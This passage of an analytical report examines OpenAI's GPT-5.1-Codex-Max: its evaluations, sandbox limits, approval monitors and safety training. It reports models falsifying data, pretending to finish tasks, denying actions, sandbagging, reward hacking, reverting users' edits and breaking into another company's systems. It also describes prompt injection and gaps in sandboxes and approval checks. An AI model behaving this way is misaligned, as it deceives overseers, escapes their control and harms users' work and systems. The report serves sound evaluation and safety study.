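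However, the test has only 20 problems, so the rise from 2% to 8% amounts to little more than one extra problem solved. The scores are presumably averages over several attempts, since 2% of 20 problems is 0.4 of a problem and 8% is 1.6. A single problem that happened to suit the new model could account for most of the rise. Later Codex models did not improve steadily either, as GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on the test than GPT-5.2-Codex. A model that fails 92% of the time is a long way from replacing a research engineer, and although the rise may be an early sign of something important, 20 problems are too few to tell.

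### Deception and sandbagging

All of these results could make the model look safer than it is if it sandbagged, meaning that it performed worse on the tests than it could. OpenAI's framework has no High threshold for sandbagging. It calls for test methods that overcome the problem, or else a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found it about as deceptive as GPT-5. Like other models, it sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished a task, broke rules or denied its actions. On some specific tasks, it deliberately underperformed or falsely reported success more often than GPT-5. Apollo thought this might reflect a stronger tendency to reward hack, which would fit the cheating METR found. Apollo judged the model probably incapable of causing catastrophic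 harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend.

OpenAI does not give the rates behind these findings, so it is hard to judge how significant the sandbagging is. METR checked its own evaluation for sandbagging and did not think it had significantly affected the results. OpenAI describes no similar check on its cyber and biology tests.

Apollo provided the most direct comparison of the model with and without compaction. It reran every task setup in which at least one attempt had used more than 100,000 tokens, this time with compaction enabled. Overall performance improved slightly, but the effect varied with the task and its difficulty, and in some settings the model did worse. Because the model and tasks were the same both times, this is better evidence about compaction than the difference between OpenAI's results and Irregular's. But a 100,000-token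 attempt fits easily into one of the model's context windows, so many of these tasks may have been too short for compaction to help much.

OpenAI summarized METR's findings on compaction slightly more favorably than METR did. OpenAI wrote that METR did not find significantly better performance with compaction, while METR had reported that the model appeared to do worse with it.

### Later cyber classifications

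By 10 December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. It released GPT-5.2-Codex eight days later and again found the model too inconsistent to reach that threshold.

On an enlarged Cyber Range, GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, passing eight of 11 scenarios compared with nine. OpenAI scored one scenario inconsistently. It gave GPT-5.2-Codex a pass for solving the scenario by an unintended route, but changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's result from a partial pass in November to a failure, although that model had also used an unintended route. If both results count as passes, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max leads by ten to eight, and if neither does, it leads by nine to seven.

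GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first launch that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The model had passed the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that it was capable enough for that rating but could not rule it out, so it classified the model as High as a precaution. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

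OpenAI still described good scores on the three tests as necessary but not sufficient. In practice, passing all three was now enough for OpenAI to apply the safeguards, which is close to what Mowshowitz had asked for in November. The safeguards included automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who often used the riskier functions.

GPT-5.3-Codex clearly outperformed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on Cyber Range, passing 12 of 15 scenarios to its nine. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all four scenarios that OpenAI had just added. On CVE-Bench, which tests consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. With three attempts at each of 34 challenges, they differed by only about three attempts out of 102.

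Seven months later, OpenAI reached the next threshold when it classified a new model, Astra, as Critical in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of its development to strengthen the safeguards, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In August, before that classification, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework itself, after OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into another company's systems.

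## Sandbox defaults and training against harmful actions

Codex starts with the same permissions as its user, so without further limits, a command from the model could delete any file the user can delete, or send it to a stranger. OpenAI restrained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by running its commands in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files an agent can change and whether it can reach the network, and by training the model to avoid certain harmful actions.

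### The two default limits

At launch, the commands Codex ran could not use the network and could change files only in the workspace, the folder where the user started Codex. According to OpenAI, blocking the network reduces the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. It also reduces the risk that a command will leak the user's code or connect to a malicious server by accident. The limit on edits protects system files and the user's other projects.

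The sandbox restricts reading much less than writing. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine, according to the OpenAI engineer Wiesen in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. If a command finds a private key in another folder, only the network block stops it from sending the key to an attacker. Even with that block, Codex sends whatever it reads to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs.

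The workspace itself is also exposed. A command that deletes the whole project breaks neither rule.

### Enforcement on each platform

In the cloud, Codex works in an isolated container that OpenAI hosts, so it can't touch the user's own machine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a later documentation page, describes two phases. During setup, the container can go online to install software and can use secrets such as passwords. OpenAI then removes the secrets, so an injected instruction can't make the agent leak them, and the agent starts work offline.

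On a Mac, Codex uses Seatbelt, a sandbox built into macOS. On Linux, it combined two operating system features at launch, Landlock and seccomp. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) explains that Landlock controls access to files, while seccomp blocks the requests a program must make to the operating system to open a network connection. Any program that a command starts inherits the same limits, so a script can't escape them by launching another script.

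Codex's sandboxing was weakest on Windows. When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or let Codex do anything. By the launch in November, they could choose between an experimental native sandbox and the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux inside Windows and so lets Codex use the Linux sandbox.

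In its documentation, OpenAI recommended WSL or a Docker container over the native Windows sandbox while that sandbox was experimental. The native sandbox blocked the network by changing the settings that programs check before connecting and by replacing common network tools with dummy versions. Wiesen calls this kind of block "advisory", because a program can ignore the settings and connect directly. The sandbox also couldn't protect folders that Windows allows everyone to change. The company's first model trained for Windows was therefore released while the Windows sandbox was still OpenAI's least reliable.

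### When a command fails in the sandbox

Suppose the model runs a command to install a missing library. The sandbox blocks the download, and the model gets an error. According to Bolin, the first prompt includes a description of the sandbox and instructions on when to ask for permission. The model can now ask to run the command outside the sandbox. If the user approves, Codex runs it with full access.

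An install command approved to run outside the sandbox gets far more permission than it needs. The installer has to reach one website, but it can then reach any website and change any file that the user can. Some package managers also run scripts that come with the packages, so approving an install may mean running a stranger's code outside the sandbox.

During an unattended 24-hour run, nobody is there to approve Codex's actions. The user can turn off approval requests and keep the sandbox, in which case Codex has to work within the sandbox's limits. The user can also remove both with a command-line option that has the alias "--yolo", but OpenAI advises against this.

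### Gaps in the protection

OpenAI first released the cloud version of Codex with no network access during tasks. Users said they understood the risks and wanted to decide for themselves. OpenAI concluded that some jobs needed the internet, such as when the agent has to install or update software the user overlooked during setup. It began letting users turn on internet access for each project, either to chosen sites or to the whole internet.

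OpenAI warned that network access could lead to prompt injection, leaked credentials or the use of code with licence restrictions. It advised users to allow only trusted sites and "safe HTTP methods", which fetch data without changing anything on the server. Even a fetch can leak a secret if an attacker gets the agent to include it in the web address. In the launch post, OpenAI recommended leaving the network off.

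The sandbox also doesn't cover tools that users add through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a model to other services. Bolin explains that the sandbox applies only to Codex's own tool for running commands, and that MCP tools have to enforce their own limits. If a user connects a company database this way, the sandbox won't stop the model from deleting records. A later post, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026), gives an example of running an MCP server in the sandbox. This can help with a server on the user's machine, but it can't restrict what a remote service does with a request.

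Approval also protects users only if they read what they approve. In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (2026) argues that approving every action by hand quickly leads to "decision fatigue", and people start to approve everything by instinct. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Some of those actions may have been harmless, and the survey did not measure security incidents.

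Codex doesn't need to ask permission for routine work inside the sandbox's limits, so it makes fewer requests, and the remaining ones are those that most need attention.

OpenAI advised developers to review the agent's work before making changes or deploying it, and thought this more important as jobs got longer. Codex helps by providing terminal logs and citing its tool calls and test results. It can also review code, but OpenAI wanted people to treat it as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for a human. The advice is sensible, but following it makes day-long runs less appealing, because they leave a person with a great deal to check.

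### Training against destructive actions

The sandbox can't distinguish useful changes in the workspace from harmful ones, so protection there depends on the model's behaviour. OpenAI gives "clean the folder" as an example of a simple request that can hide a dangerous operation. The model might run `git clean -xfd`, which deletes every file that the version-control program Git isn't tracking, and Git can't restore them.

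OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. For example, if a user corrected a file while Codex was working, the model might undo the correction. To train against this, OpenAI had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max worked. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was rewarded if it did not revert them.

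GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75 on OpenAI's new test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions, compared with 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex. If the score is the share of cases passed, the new model still failed one case in four. OpenAI does not give the number of cases or say whether GPT-5.1-Codex was also trained with the simulated user. If it wasn't, its four-point gain over GPT-5-Codex came without that training, and it's hard to know how much of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's further five-point gain to credit to the training.

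Long sessions may be harder than the test, because compaction shortens the record of the model's own edits, which could make it harder for the model to tell which edits are the user's. OpenAI reports no separate score for sessions with compaction.

### Perfect scores on malware and prompt injection

OpenAI also trained the model to refuse to write malware. It generated artificial requests, code samples and computer setups related to malware, and used them to teach the model to refuse high-risk requests while still helping with legitimate work that uses similar techniques, such as programming the core of an operating system. On test cases written by OpenAI's policy experts, the model refused 100% of the time, the same as GPT-5-Codex. An earlier model, codex-1, refused 98% of the time.

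To protect against prompt injection, OpenAI trained the model to rank instructions by their source, so that text in a file or on a web page doesn't override the user's request. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ignored every attack in OpenAI's test, while GPT-5-Codex and codex-1 each ignored 98%.

These perfect scores probably reflect the design of the tests more than the model's abilities. Older models already score 98% or more, which leaves almost no room to show improvement. The malware test also counts only refusals, so a model that refused all programming requests would get full marks. One of OpenAI's prompt injection examples is an instruction to give "HACKED!" as the final answer. A real attacker would more likely disguise the instruction as an ordinary part of the job, such as a setup step in a project's documentation.

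OpenAI did not treat prompt injection as solved either, since its launch post still gave it as the reason to keep the network off. The malware result deserves similar caution because OpenAI considered the model its most capable yet in cybersecurity.

### The fall in the mental health score

OpenAI also ran its usual safety tests for chat models, which measure how often a model avoids breaking OpenAI's policies in conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max matched or beat GPT-5.1-thinking, a general-purpose model, in 12 of the 13 categories. The exception was mental health, where it scored 0.519 to GPT-5.1-thinking's 0.684, so nearly half of its answers failed.

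OpenAI gave these tests little weight because it neither intended the model for general chat nor planned to deploy it that way. It also said the error rates do not represent ordinary use because the test conversations were deliberately difficult. Both points are fair for a programming tool but less reassuring for the API, where other companies could build the model into their own products from December, although OpenAI recommended it only for coding agents. The decline was specific to mental health. The score for emotional reliance on the model, a related category, rose from 0.785 to 0.917, and the score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) stayed at 0.967.

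### How the defaults have changed

By May 2026 the two basic limits were still in place, but OpenAI had changed how it enforced them on Linux and Windows.

| Platform | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Isolated container | Isolated container |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | seccomp and Landlock | seccomp and bubblewrap |
| Windows | Experimental native sandbox, or WSL | Native sandbox by default, or WSL2 |

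The biggest change was on Windows. OpenAI wanted the Windows firewall to block the agent's network access, but the firewall couldn't distinguish the agent's commands from the user's other programs while both ran under the same account. Wiesen writes that Codex solves this by creating two extra Windows accounts and running commands under one of them. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the offline account, whatever settings a program uses.

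Creating the accounts and firewall rules requires an administrator's permission, which some companies don't give. Codex then falls back to a version of the sandbox without them, which OpenAI's *Windows* describes as weaker. Some Windows users therefore still have a network block that a program can bypass. OpenAI now recommends the native sandbox for most people and suggests WSL2 for those who need Linux tools or can't get either native version to work.

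Codex recommends read-only mode in folders without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo. Even in a writable workspace, it protects the .git folder, where Git keeps a project's history. Web search is on by default, but it returns results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This reduces exposure to prompt injection, though OpenAI still tells users not to trust the results.

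Codex now always asks for approval before an MCP tool action that is labelled as destructive. This helps only if the tool's developer has labelled the action correctly.

Approval requests still go to the user by default, but users can send them to a second AI agent instead. This reviewer checks for problems such as data leaks, attempts to find passwords and destructive actions. It rejects the most dangerous requests, and if the review fails or times out, the action does not run. The reviewer could help people who have stopped reading the requests, and it makes unattended runs more practical. But Willison points out that, unlike a sandbox, such checks rely on a model judging each action correctly.
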